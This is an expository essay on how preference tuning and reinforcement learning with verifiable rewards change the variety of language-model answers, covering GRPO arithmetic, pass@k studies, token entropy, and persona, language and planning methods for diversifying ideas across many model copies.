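To separate real narrowing from the removal of wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured variety again among the correct answers only. When the task was to follow exact instructions about format, 83% of the loss in variety remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% on math problems. On two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%, although the tuned model's correct programs were still more alike in structure. The objection that tuning mostly removes mistakes therefore holds for the programming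 problems but not for the other tasks.

None of these tasks involves invention. Bisht and colleagues argue that preference tuning is poorly suited to generating scientific hypotheses because it pushes models toward what raters already believe. For instance, a model asked for better battery materials might keep proposing well-known families of compounds. Their experiment with 12 models found similar hypotheses, but it included no base models, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from that of shared training text. They also note that when an AI research system criticizes and ranks its own ideas, it only reorders ideas it has already generated, so ranking can't add a compound that no copy proposed.

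## How reinforcement learning on reasoning changes what many attempts reach

Preference tuning narrows a model's answers partly because raters like familiar text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also reduce variety, even though it has no raters and rewards an unusual route to the right answer as much as the standard one. It can only reward routes the model produces during training, and it also changes the weights that produce all the others.

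Reinforcement learning on reasoning can produce a model that solves more problems than before on its first attempt, but fewer when it gets several hundred attempts at each. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and some have trained models that do better at both.

### One step of training

A common form of RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, set out in formulas. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then calculates an advantage for each attempt,

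Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. It adjusts the weights to make every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much a single step can change.

If one attempt in a group of eight is right, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four are right, each right attempt gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1, so a lone success has more influence than one of several. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step.

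When the success rate on a problem is p, a group of eight attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^8. Zhou calculates this probability as 43.0% when p is 10%, 92.3% when p is 1%, and 98.4% when p is 0.2%. At a success rate of 0.2%, it would take about 63 groups, on average, to produce one with anything to learn from.

### How a correct route disappears

In principle, a rare success could still become a common one. The formula for ideal tuning in the previous section also applies to rewards of 1 and 0. It turns a success rate of p into

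p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β again sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.1, a success rate of 0.2% becomes 97.8%. Zhou therefore attributes the loss of rare routes to the small number of attempts in real training. While one problem produces group after group of failures, other problems keep changing the weights that all of them share, and those changes tend to make the model more certain of its usual approach. By the time the rare route would have turned up, it may be too unlikely to appear at all.

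Training can also shift probability from a rare correct method to a common correct one. Suppose, as the simplest case, that a single choice determines which method a copy uses. A training step then changes each option's score (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) by the product of the step size, the option's probability and its advantage. The score of a correct method that the model uses 30% of the time therefore rises 30 times as much as that of a correct method it uses 1% of the time. The table shows two such steps, with a step size of 5 and the advantage taken as the reward minus the average reward.

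| Method | Before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 30% | 77% | 95% |
| Rare and correct | 1% | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| Wrong | 69% | 22% | 5% |

The success rate rises from 31% to 95%, while the rare method becomes half as common even though it always gives the right answer. The example uses the average effect of a step rather than a sample of eight attempts, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the drop.

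The loss matters most when the rare route is the only one that solves some other problem. If its probability on that problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, success on the first attempt drops by less than one percentage point, which a developer would hardly notice. But the chance that at least one of 256 attempts solves the problem falls from about 92% (1 − 0.99^256) to about 2.5% (1 − 0.9999^256). Getting back to 92% would take roughly 25,700 attempts.

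### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

Much of the debate began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue and colleagues. As Zhou summarizes it, RLVR can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at large k, and Yue and colleagues found this across several algorithms, model families and types of task. The trained model has a higher success rate with few attempts, but the base model overtakes it as the number of attempts grows.

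Zhou's own experiment shows where such a crossing can occur. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, with GRPO on olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. The figures for the trained model are averages of three training runs.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
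| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The base model overtook the trained one between 64 and 256 attempts. The final gap was small, although all three runs finished below the base model. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, the base model did not overtake the trained one. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 97.2% of the problems and the base model 96.2%.

Ba and colleagues found that the curves crossed at far fewer attempts. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and compared each with the model it started from. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained model did worse with both 16 and 32 attempts.

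Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them, to find out which ones account for the losses. In one group, the base model solved each problem in fewer than 10% of attempts but would have a better than 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Their success rates were between about 0.2% and 10%, the range in which groups of eight attempts often contain no success. On these problems, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points.

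Zhou then altered the training to skip the GRPO update on any problem the base model had failed eight times in a row, and instead penalize the model for moving away from the base model's answers. With this change, pass@256 on the rarely solved problems rose by about 2 points. On the Omni-MATH test, pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, beating both columns of the table.

Protecting rarely solved problems removed the loss, which is good evidence that training does its damage on those problems. The size of the damage is less certain. Zhou reports that the trained model lost 654 rarely solved problems but only 201 problems in total, and the total should be at least as large as the count of rarely solved ones.

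Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small math model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before RLVR and right afterward. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, and it was already fairly reliable at finding these solutions, with 23.5% of single attempts correct.

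Some of the apparent gain in that study came from learning the required answer format. In another small model, a short period of RLVR raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of all answers in that format rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy changed much less when Du and colleagues ignored the format. A further 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy measured this way from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the reasoning too.

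### When training extends what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning sometimes makes rare correct answers more likely. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. They first sampled 128 answers to each training question. Questions that a model never answered correctly in those samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on these alone produced about 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. The models answered some of these questions correctly during training, which then reinforced those answers.

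An answer that never appears in 128 samples may only be rare, since an answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of not appearing. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the facts that the trained ones recalled on the first attempt. Training had mostly made facts the models already knew easier to recall. A fact is also easier to recover through repeated sampling than a long proof, because a proof needs many steps to go right in the same attempt.

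The model's earlier training also seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch and tried RLVR at different points during that training. Applied directly to the base model, RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first trained the model on worked solutions, as developers usually do, RLVR still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing others have reported comes largely from the training on worked solutions, not from RLVR.

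A more modest interpretation of their results is that whether RLVR seemed to extend or reduce the model's reach depended partly on where the comparison began. The worked solutions had already raised pass@32 considerably before RLVR lowered it a little, and once the base model had been trained on 10 billion tokens of text, both kinds of training ended with about the same pass@32. Training on about 23 different solutions per problem, without RLVR, gave a higher pass@32 than either. Starting from a base model doesn't guarantee a gain, since Zhou's model was a base model too.

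The largest experiment, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also applied RLVR to a base model, this one with a trillion weights. Success within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then leveled off, while success on the first attempt kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. Some of the early rise may simply have come from longer answers. The base model seldom wrote out its reasoning, and during this stage the limit on answer length grew from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, which allowed solutions that had been too long before.

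Tang and colleagues also argue that RLVR can't invent a mathematical concept or proof technique that was missing from the original training text, but they did not test this. Language models have since helped make mathematical discoveries, so such a limit, if it exists, does not rule out new results.

A stronger model can supply a few of the correct solutions that a model fails to produce itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and they trained the smaller model on those solutions. They then applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

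The new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed 256 times, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved problems fell to 350, which includes 38 that the starting models had solved. The models didn't extend their reach by practice alone, since the solutions came from another model, but 20 solutions per round is very little help.

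The effect of plain RLVR varies widely around the average. RLVR cut one model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. It raised another model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, from 12.2% to 36.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points, but this gain equals seven or eight problems.

Evidence on how long to train conflicts. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, for the finding that longer and carefully controlled RLVR can extend what a model solves. In one of Zhou's comparisons, runs of 300 and 1,000 steps both reached a pass@1 of 25.0%, but the longer run had a lower pass@256, at 68.4% compared with 70.2%. The longer run had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding one raised its pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered its pass@1 to 23.8%. Each result comes from a single run,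 so they only hint that how training is controlled matters more than how long it lasts.

Other training methods may lose less. Ba and colleagues tested evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to a model's weights to make many slightly altered versions, scores each one, and moves the model's weights toward those of the best versions. On average, the trained model beat the starting model with 1, 16 and 32 attempts, although GRPO improved the first attempt more.

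The altered versions differ only by random noise in their weights, but each has its own probability of solving a problem, so a team of them would have the same advantage over identical copies as separate inventors do. However, Ba and colleagues tested only the finished model, not a team of altered versions.

### A search agent that beat sixteen attempts with two

In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research reports a larger improvement on a different kind of task. The team trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search a large collection of biomedical abstracts and write reports on what it found. Each report's score was the share of required facts it contained. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher, on average, than the best of 16 from the original model.

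The team takes this as evidence that the trained model solves problems the original can't solve in 16 attempts. A graded score doesn't quite show that, because the average best score would also rise if the trained model added one or two more facts to every report, even if the original model could find each of those facts in at least one of its attempts.

A second task provides more direct evidence, because each question had a single correct answer. After training on other questions, the model solved, in some of its attempts, 37% of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. No question went from being solved every time to never being solved. But with only 16 attempts, a model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing every time, so the original model would also have solved some of these questions in a second set of 16.

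Training might extend a model's reach on long tasks in particular, because improvements at each step multiply. Suppose a search takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts, so a thousand copies would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, about one attempt in eight will finish. The trained model may take no step that the original couldn't, yet it solves a problem that was out of reach in practice. Real steps aren't independent, and a search can often recover from a mistake, but the same effect should appear whenever a task needs many things to go right.

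The table lists the conditions of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Starting model | Attempts compared | Effect of training at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Base model, olympiad problems | 256 | Down 0.8 points |
| Ba and colleagues, GRPO | Three models with earlier tuning | 16 and 32 | Down in 15 of 18 comparisons |
| Bansal and colleagues, RLVR only | Small base model | 32 | Up |
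| Bansal and colleagues, after worked solutions | The same model with earlier tuning | 32 | Slightly down |
| Tang and colleagues | Very large base model | 1,024 | Up at first, then level |
| Cai and colleagues, with a teacher's solutions | Five models, some with earlier tuning | 256 | Up 9.8 points |
| *KARL* | Tuned model with a search tool | 16 | Up |

The table can't show which condition matters most, because the experiments differ in too many ways. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and most of them suggest that what matters is whether correct attempts turn up during training. Adding a few solutions from a teacher turned a small loss into a large gain, and protecting the problems with no successes prevented a loss. Gains are easier to get from a model that has had little earlier training, because it still has a lot to learn about writing out its reasoning and presenting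 an answer. Long tasks leave more room for improvement than short ones. The gains reported for 16 or 32 attempts might not last with more attempts. In Zhou's experiment, the trained model was ahead at both 16 and 64.

### Token entropy and the number of methods

Developers often watch for narrowing by tracking token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, averaged over everything it writes. Cui and colleagues explained why it falls in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give their result in this form:

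change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log-probability of a token, change in its score).

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when training tends to raise the scores of tokens that were already likely and lower those of unlikely ones. The common method in the earlier example gained most for this reason. Yu and colleagues checked the relation on 44 stretches of training, and it correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a typical error of about 13% in the size of the change.

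The relation explains how a model becomes more certain but not what it becomes certain about. Suppose a model writes 200-token solutions to a problem and uses two methods equally often. One token determines the method, 20 others are free choices between two equally likely words, and the rest are fully determined. Each choice has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, so averaged over 200 tokens, the method contributes 0.0035 and the wording 0.069. If training removed one method, it would halve the number of methods but lower token entropy by only about 5%. If it fixed the wording and kept both methods, entropy would fall by about 95%.

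Failed attempts distort the measure further. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six versions of RLVR and found that, in all 12 cases, the model was more uncertain from token to token in its failed attempts than in its successful ones. When they compared failures and successes on the same questions, the difference was clear in ten of the 12. A model that learns to avoid errors will therefore usually lose token entropy, even if it keeps all its correct methods.

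To count methods directly, Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by main strategy and calculated the effective number of methods in the same way as the effective number of ideas. All 12 models had fewer effective methods after training, but most losses were modest. The models kept between 84% and 99.9% of the original number.

One version of RLVR, called GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the smaller model kept 84% of its effective number of methods for solving a problem, and the larger kept 86%. These were the biggest losses at each size, so entropy was somewhat informative, but the losses were much smaller than near-zero entropy would suggest. Among the smaller models, the one trained with a version called Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and the best average accuracy.

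The number of methods a model kept was a better guide than token entropy to how it did over repeated attempts. Models that kept more methods tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.81 among six of the smaller models and 1.00 among five of the larger ones. These correlations come from very few models, with one training run each, and another language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. Still, a count of distinct correct methods would be more useful than token entropy to someone choosing a model to run as a thousand copies.

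### From known answers to invention

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, and pass@k can miss the variety an inventor needs because it gives full credit for one correct answer, however the model reached it. A model that could solve a problem in ten ways could lose nine of them and keep a perfect score. Though harmless on a math test, that loss would matter to the health charity if the one remaining design for a vaccine cooler needed a material that no village could get.

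Pass@k can also overstate ability, because it counts lucky answers as successes. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. One of the starting models that Cai and colleagues used solved 46.7% of the 2024 problems within 256 attempts. Some of those successes could be wrong arguments that happened to end in the right number, though models don't guess at random. A starting model whose errors are more varied than the trained model's would reach more right answers by luck, so part of the reach it seems to lose in training could be these lucky answers. Luck is less likely to produce a working invention, such as a refrigerator, than a correct AIME answer.

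Known problems also differ from inventions in that somebody has already solved them, usually with methods that appear in the model's training text. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may be combining familiar steps in an uncommon order. An invention may need a step that no copy produces, and pass@k can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero without millions of attempts.

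It is also unclear how far a change in mathematical reasoning carries over to open-ended ideas. Developers can't apply RLVR directly to "invent a better cooler" unless a program can check the designs. The Olmo 3 stories in the previous section don't suggest that RLVR adds much to the sameness left by preference tuning, but they come from one small model.

The tests do measure well a trade-off that any team of copies faces. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, one version of RLVR raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 77.2% when it always chose the most likely token. Its success within 64 attempts fell only from 94.8% to 92.6%, and it kept 89% of its effective number of methods. A charity that could afford to build and test five coolers should gladly accept that trade-off, and so should a company whose project needs hundreds of steps in a row to go right.

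The trade-off looks worse for someone who can easily check thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed. But a company that trains a model usually still has the base model it started from, and can run copies of both. It could give a problem to the trained copies first and, if they hadn't solved it after a hundred or so attempts, pass it to copies of the base model, which may still find a solution by the route that training removed.

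## Different prompts, personas and contexts

Copies that share a prompt sample their answers from the same distribution. Temperature and training change that distribution, but a user can also give each copy a different one by varying its persona, reasoning language or set of documents. How much this helps depends on how much the distributions overlap and whether the prompt contains anything the model didn't already know.

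### Variety between contexts and within them

Let C be the context a copy starts with and Y the kind of idea it proposes. The entropy of the whole collection of ideas is the sum of two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y;C) + H(Y|C).

H(Y|C) is the average entropy of the ideas from copies that share a context, and it comes from random sampling. I(Y;C) is the mutual information between context and idea, which measures how much knowing a copy's context helps predict its idea. It is zero if every context leads to the same mix of ideas.

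With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits, and the effective number of ideas is 2 raised to the entropy. Adding the two parts of the entropy therefore multiplies the two kinds of variety. Suppose half the copies have a potter persona and propose a clay jar 90% of the time and melting salts 10% of the time, while the other half have a chemist persona with the shares reversed. Each half has an entropy of 0.47 bits, or 1.38 effective ideas. Together, the two halves propose the jar and the salts equally often, so the whole collection has an entropy of 1 bit, or two effective ideas. The difference between the personas accounts for the remaining 0.53 bits, which multiplies the variety by 1.45.

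Contexts can't add more entropy than they have. Eight equally likely contexts have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so they can multiply the variety by eight at most, and only if no two of them ever lead to the same idea. A thousand contexts could in principle add almost 10 bits. But a context can also narrow the ideas of the copies that share it. If the potter persona made copies think only of jars, the entropy within contexts, H(Y|C), would fall, and the total could rise very little or even shrink.

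### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

The fitness-product experiment by Deng and colleagues most directly compares varied prompts with varied people. They recruited 121 people online and excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, to guard against help from language models. The remaining 99 people each proposed ten products, as did 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o without a persona, 99 with "creative" personas and 99 with ordinary ones.

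The table uses Deng and colleagues' 810 combinations and 28 single categories of product. Its last column shows how many new categories each additional idea added to a participant's list.

| Source of ideas | Combinations covered | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o with creative personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
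| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

(People's ideas covered 209 combinations in the temperature test because a separate run of the labeling model sorted them slightly differently.)

Deng and colleagues propose two reasons why the sessions without personas produced a narrow range of ideas. One is that a model pools knowledge that people hold separately, so every session starts from the same combined store. The other is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. Fixation affected people and GPT-4o equally, so it can't explain the gap between them.

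Pooling alone would not make first ideas alike, though. Picking a person at random and taking their first idea gives the same spread of ideas as drawing from a perfect pool of everybody's first ideas, because H(Y) already includes the differences between people. Something must also have made the common ideas more common. Deng and colleagues mention preference tuning as a further influence, and the comparisons of base and tuned models make later training a likely cause. Their own experiment had no base model, so it can't separate the effect of pooling from that of preference tuning.

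### Famous founders and ordinary people

The creative personas were real people named in the prompts. Most had founded or co-founded fitness companies, such as John Foley of Peloton and Payal Kadakia of ClassPass. The list of 99 also has executives, investors, athletes such as the golfer Rory McIlroy, and a few people with only a loose connection to fitness, such as Daniel Ek of Spotify. ChatGPT helped compile the list, so some of the one-line descriptions may contain mistakes.

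Deng and colleagues drew the ordinary personas at random from more than 200,000 synthetic ones that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had published. They included an award-winning ink chemist, a dairy farmer who hosts farm tours, and a college student who enjoys Zumba. Most had nothing to do with fitness.

Deng and colleagues had predicted that the ordinary personas would do better. Writers often mention famous founders together, so a model may associate them all with similar ideas. On this view, a persona works by making a session draw on a different part of what the model knows, whether or not the person is creative.

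The result fits that prediction, but nearly all the creative personas came from one industry, while the ordinary ones came from many. Ninety-nine famous people from 99 unrelated fields might have done as well as the ordinary personas. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing varied backgrounds than for choosing ordinary people.

The advantage of ordinary personas over creative ones was smaller in two newer models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, creative personas covered 172 combinations and ordinary ones 198. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 196 and 215.

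Without personas, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered only 4.2 categories, which Deng and colleagues suspect is due to recent training for reliability and for long tasks. This narrowing doesn't seem to happen in every new model, since the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 9.1. Ordinary personas raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figure to 13.1, so its weights still held much of the variety that the default prompt didn't bring out.

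Personas reduced the variety of ideas within each list. An ordinary persona lowered the number of new categories per idea from 1.02 to 0.88, probably because it stays in the context and influences all ten ideas. A model given the persona of an ink chemist, for example, may start with an unusual idea and then propose similar ones. In the newer models, personas of famous founders also reduced variety.

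### Telling copies to revise their lists

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues tried to counter fixation. They told GPT-4o to write ten short titles, make them bolder and more different from one another, then describe each product in a sentence. A new group of people followed a similar procedure, and 83 remained after exclusions. The table compares equal groups of 83.

| Source of ideas | Combinations, one idea at a time | Combinations, with revision |
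|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

People who simply listed their ideas covered 196 combinations, and GPT-4o with personas and revision covered 22% more. Telling people to revise didn't help them. Deng and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of not thinking about a white bear after being told not to. Online participants may also have had little reason to put effort into rewriting ten ideas, while a model does the extra work whenever it is prompted to.

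Revision probably accounts for only part of the model's gain. The new procedure also had GPT-4o write all ten ideas at once, starting from short titles, and the version with personas added steps for thinking about what the persona would value. When Deng and colleagues instead had GPT-4o revise the lists it had written one idea at a time, the number of combinations rose only from 190 to 203 with personas and from 85 to 103 without them. In that test, the model's lead over people shrank from 44 combinations to seven.

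The lead also depends on the measure. In one of two checks with embeddings, the ideas from personas with revision were the most varied. In the other, people's ideas scored 11.6 for diversity and the best GPT-4o set scored 10.1. People's more varied wording raises their scores on embedding measures, so this doesn't overturn the result. But the ranking of conditions was more consistent than the best condition's lead over people. On combinations, personas with revision ranked first among the conditions with all three models.

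### What a product category can show

Deng and colleagues illustrate their categories with a portable dumbbell set for travelers, which they label as strength training, convenience and traditional equipment. A folding barbell and a weight that the traveler fills with water would presumably get the same three labels, although an engineer would call them different inventions. Many clever designs for travel strength equipment might therefore add only one combination to the count, which is as much as a suggestion to eat more fruit can add.

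The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o sorted the ideas, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them again, its labels matched GPT-4o's 77% of the time. Each idea needs three labels, so if the disagreements were independent, the two models would have put about 45% of the ideas in the same combination. The main result still held with Gemini's labels. People covered 224 combinations, ordinary personas 227, and sessions without personas 90.

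The human benchmark was also modest, since the participants were members of the public answering an online survey about a familiar subject. Deng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's ideas were new, feasible or useful. Their experiment is good evidence that personas can make copies cover as many broad kinds of product as the public does. It provides little evidence about a problem like the vaccine cooler, where the most valuable differences between inventors may lie in technical details that only a few of them know.

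### Personas on other tasks

In the study of products for college students, Terwiesch and colleagues compared three ways of varying the prompt. They ran 20 sessions of GPT-4o with a different student persona in each, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Another 20 sessions each had a design constraint, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope. A further 20 began with a randomly chosen Shakespeare sonnet. Each session produced 100 ideas, and the researchers measured the diversity of 100 ideas drawn at random from each set of 2,000.

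Twenty contexts can add at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, whatever they contain, but the measured gain in diversity varied with the kind of context. Diversity was 0.679 with the plain prompt, 0.686 with sonnets, 0.735 with constraints and 0.757 with personas, compared with 0.773 for real students. Personas closed about 83% of the gap between the plain prompt and the students, and sonnets closed about 7%. A sonnet makes a session's context unique, but knowing the sonnet barely helps predict which products the session will propose, so I(Y;C) stays close to zero.

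Terwiesch and colleagues didn't test personas in sessions that wrote only one idea each, so the gain for copies working separately could be different.

Stranger personas did not add more variety. Terwiesch and colleagues tried five sets of personas, ranging from nearly identical first-year business students to Mars colonists and a sentient cloud. With the business-student personas, GPT-4o's ideas scored 0.088 lower on diversity than real students' ideas, almost as large a gap as with no persona. Varied but realistic student personas produced significantly more diverse ideas than the Mars colonist and sentient cloud personas. The stranger personas led to kinds of ideas that people had not proposed, but those ideas were similar to one another.

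Personas can also make ideas more alike. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed GPT-4 ideas from an earlier study of businesses that reuse materials, and found that random personas had increased similarity in all four comparisons. In one, the average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560, compared with 0.254 for people's ideas. It isn't clear why personas had the opposite effect on this task.

In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) varied personality instead of background. They crossed five personality traits, each with two opposite values, to make 32 profiles, and told each copy to write as a person with one of them. The table gives the average distance between a model's answers, before and after adding the profiles, as a percentage of the average distance between people's answers to the same request.

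| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans for a phone | 18% → 93% | 67% → 96% | 66% → 93% |
| New uses for an everyday object | 53% → 51% | 31% → 74% | 65% → 77% |
| Very short stories | 37% → 62% | 49% → 70% | 45% → 72% |

The profiles helped in eight of the nine cases, but every estimate stayed below the human level, and only Claude Sonnet's slogans were within the margin of error of it. The improvement was largest for slogans, where a cheerful or anxious tone can change most of a six-word text. The exception was GPT-5.4's uses for objects such as a shoe or a car tire, where the slight drop could be due to chance. A personality profile contains no knowledge of shoes or tires, so it may help invention less than a profession would, though Claude Sonnet's large gain on the same task is some evidence against this explanation.

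### Thinking in other languages

A context can steer a copy without describing a person. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They started the reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into another language, and the model usually continued in that language. A second insertion made it answer in English.

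Fifteen copies of Qwen3-8B that reasoned in English gave about 4.3 different answers to an open-ended question. When each copy reasoned in a different language, they gave about 6.6. On a 100-point scale, quality ratings were only about one to two points lower for reasoning in other languages than in English.

Mixing languages caused only part of the increase. Copies that all used the same language gave about 5.3 different answers, averaged over the 15 languages. So a little under half of the gain came from using languages in which copies vary more, which raises H(Y|C), and the rest came from differences between languages. Copies that all used Hebrew gave 6.2 different answers. With one of the other models, the best single language did slightly better than the mixture.

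Xu and Zhang found that a model's answers tended to be more varied when it reasoned in languages whose internal representations were further from those of English, possibly because developers do less of the later training that makes answers less varied in those languages. This would fit the result for Qwen, a Chinese company's model, whose answers were hardly more varied when it reasoned in Chinese than in English. But the experiment did not test this explanation.

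Xu and Zhang also sampled up to 200 answers, each in a language chosen at random from about 100. The number of different answers grew more and more slowly as they sampled more, but it leveled off later than with any single language they tried.

### Planning the directions first

Sharing one plan among the copies keeps them from all writing the same list. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had a model propose five broad directions for a task, then assigned 30 separate runs to each, for a total of 150 ideas. They tested three models on stories, slogans and new uses for objects.

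They compared this with the much simpler method of telling every copy to make its response stand out from others that the same task might produce. This raised the average distance between ideas by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and used only about 10% more tokens. Automatic quality scores also rose. Planning increased variety more, and combining the two gave the best balance of variety, quality and token use. Some methods that generated 150 ideas and then had copies write new ones unlike those they had seen also produced varied collections, but they used far more tokens because they generated everything twice.

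A plan can spread copies more evenly than random personas do, because it assigns the same number of copies to each direction. But with five equal directions, the differences between directions can multiply the variety by at most five. One run of the model also chooses all five, so if that run doesn't produce the idea of storing vaccines underground, none of the 150 copies will receive that direction. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the methods with one another, not with people, so we can't tell from their results how much of the range of people's ideas a plan recovers.

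### Who supplies the variety

The model chose the directions in the planning experiment, but in most of the other experiments the differences came from outside the model. Xu and Zhang picked the languages, and a simple program could have generated the combinations of personality traits. For a company running a thousand copies, the source of the differences affects how much work people still have to do and how far the company can extend the method.

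The ordinary personas that worked so well for Deng and colleagues came from a collection that Tencent researchers built largely by showing a language model web pages and having it describe who might write or read them. The collection therefore includes people like "A close friend who has known Jacque Snow since the first grade", whom a model asked to invent 99 people would be unlikely to think of. The personas' variety comes from the web pages, and so from the many people who wrote them.

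If every copy invents its own persona, the personas come from the same narrow pool as the ideas. If the effective number of personas among a thousand copies is only 12, the differences between personas can multiply the variety of ideas by at most 12. A program can avoid this limit by combining random entries from long lists. Forty professions, forty places and forty hobbies make 64,000 personas, but somebody still has to compile lists of traits that matter for the task, as the sonnets show.

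People can also contribute by choosing the problems. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o the needs behind 100 students' ideas and had it find a different solution to each. The resulting ideas had a diversity of 0.739, not far below that of the ideas produced with personas. A business might prefer this method because it directs the copies to problems that real customers have. Deng and colleagues suggest that a fitness company could similarly write personas for customers such as a new mother returning to exercise or a rural user with no gym nearby. They would judge a set of personas by how varied its first ideas are, not by how realistic each persona is.

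### A persona is not a life

Deng and colleagues describe a persona as a cue that changes where the model samples. They reject the idea that it gives a copy the equivalent of a different life, even if ordinary personas can match the range of 99 people. Picking one of 200,000 personas adds less than 18 bits of information to the prompt. Everything else a copy writes about a dairy farmer's work comes from the weights, and a second copy with the same persona has the same weights. Two real dairy farmers, by contrast, each know things about their own land and animals that nobody has written down.

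Steering can still be very valuable, because the weights hold far more than a default prompt brings out. Suppose a good idea has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing under the default prompt, but a 10% chance under one of a hundred personas. A thousand copies with the default prompt would have about a 10% chance of finding it. If the copies were divided equally among the personas, ten would have the right one, and the chance would be at least 65%. Personas give the copies different chances of success on the same problem, which is the advantage that separate inventors have. They can't help if the idea needs a fact missing from the weights, and they may not help if every persona leads to the same mistaken assumption.

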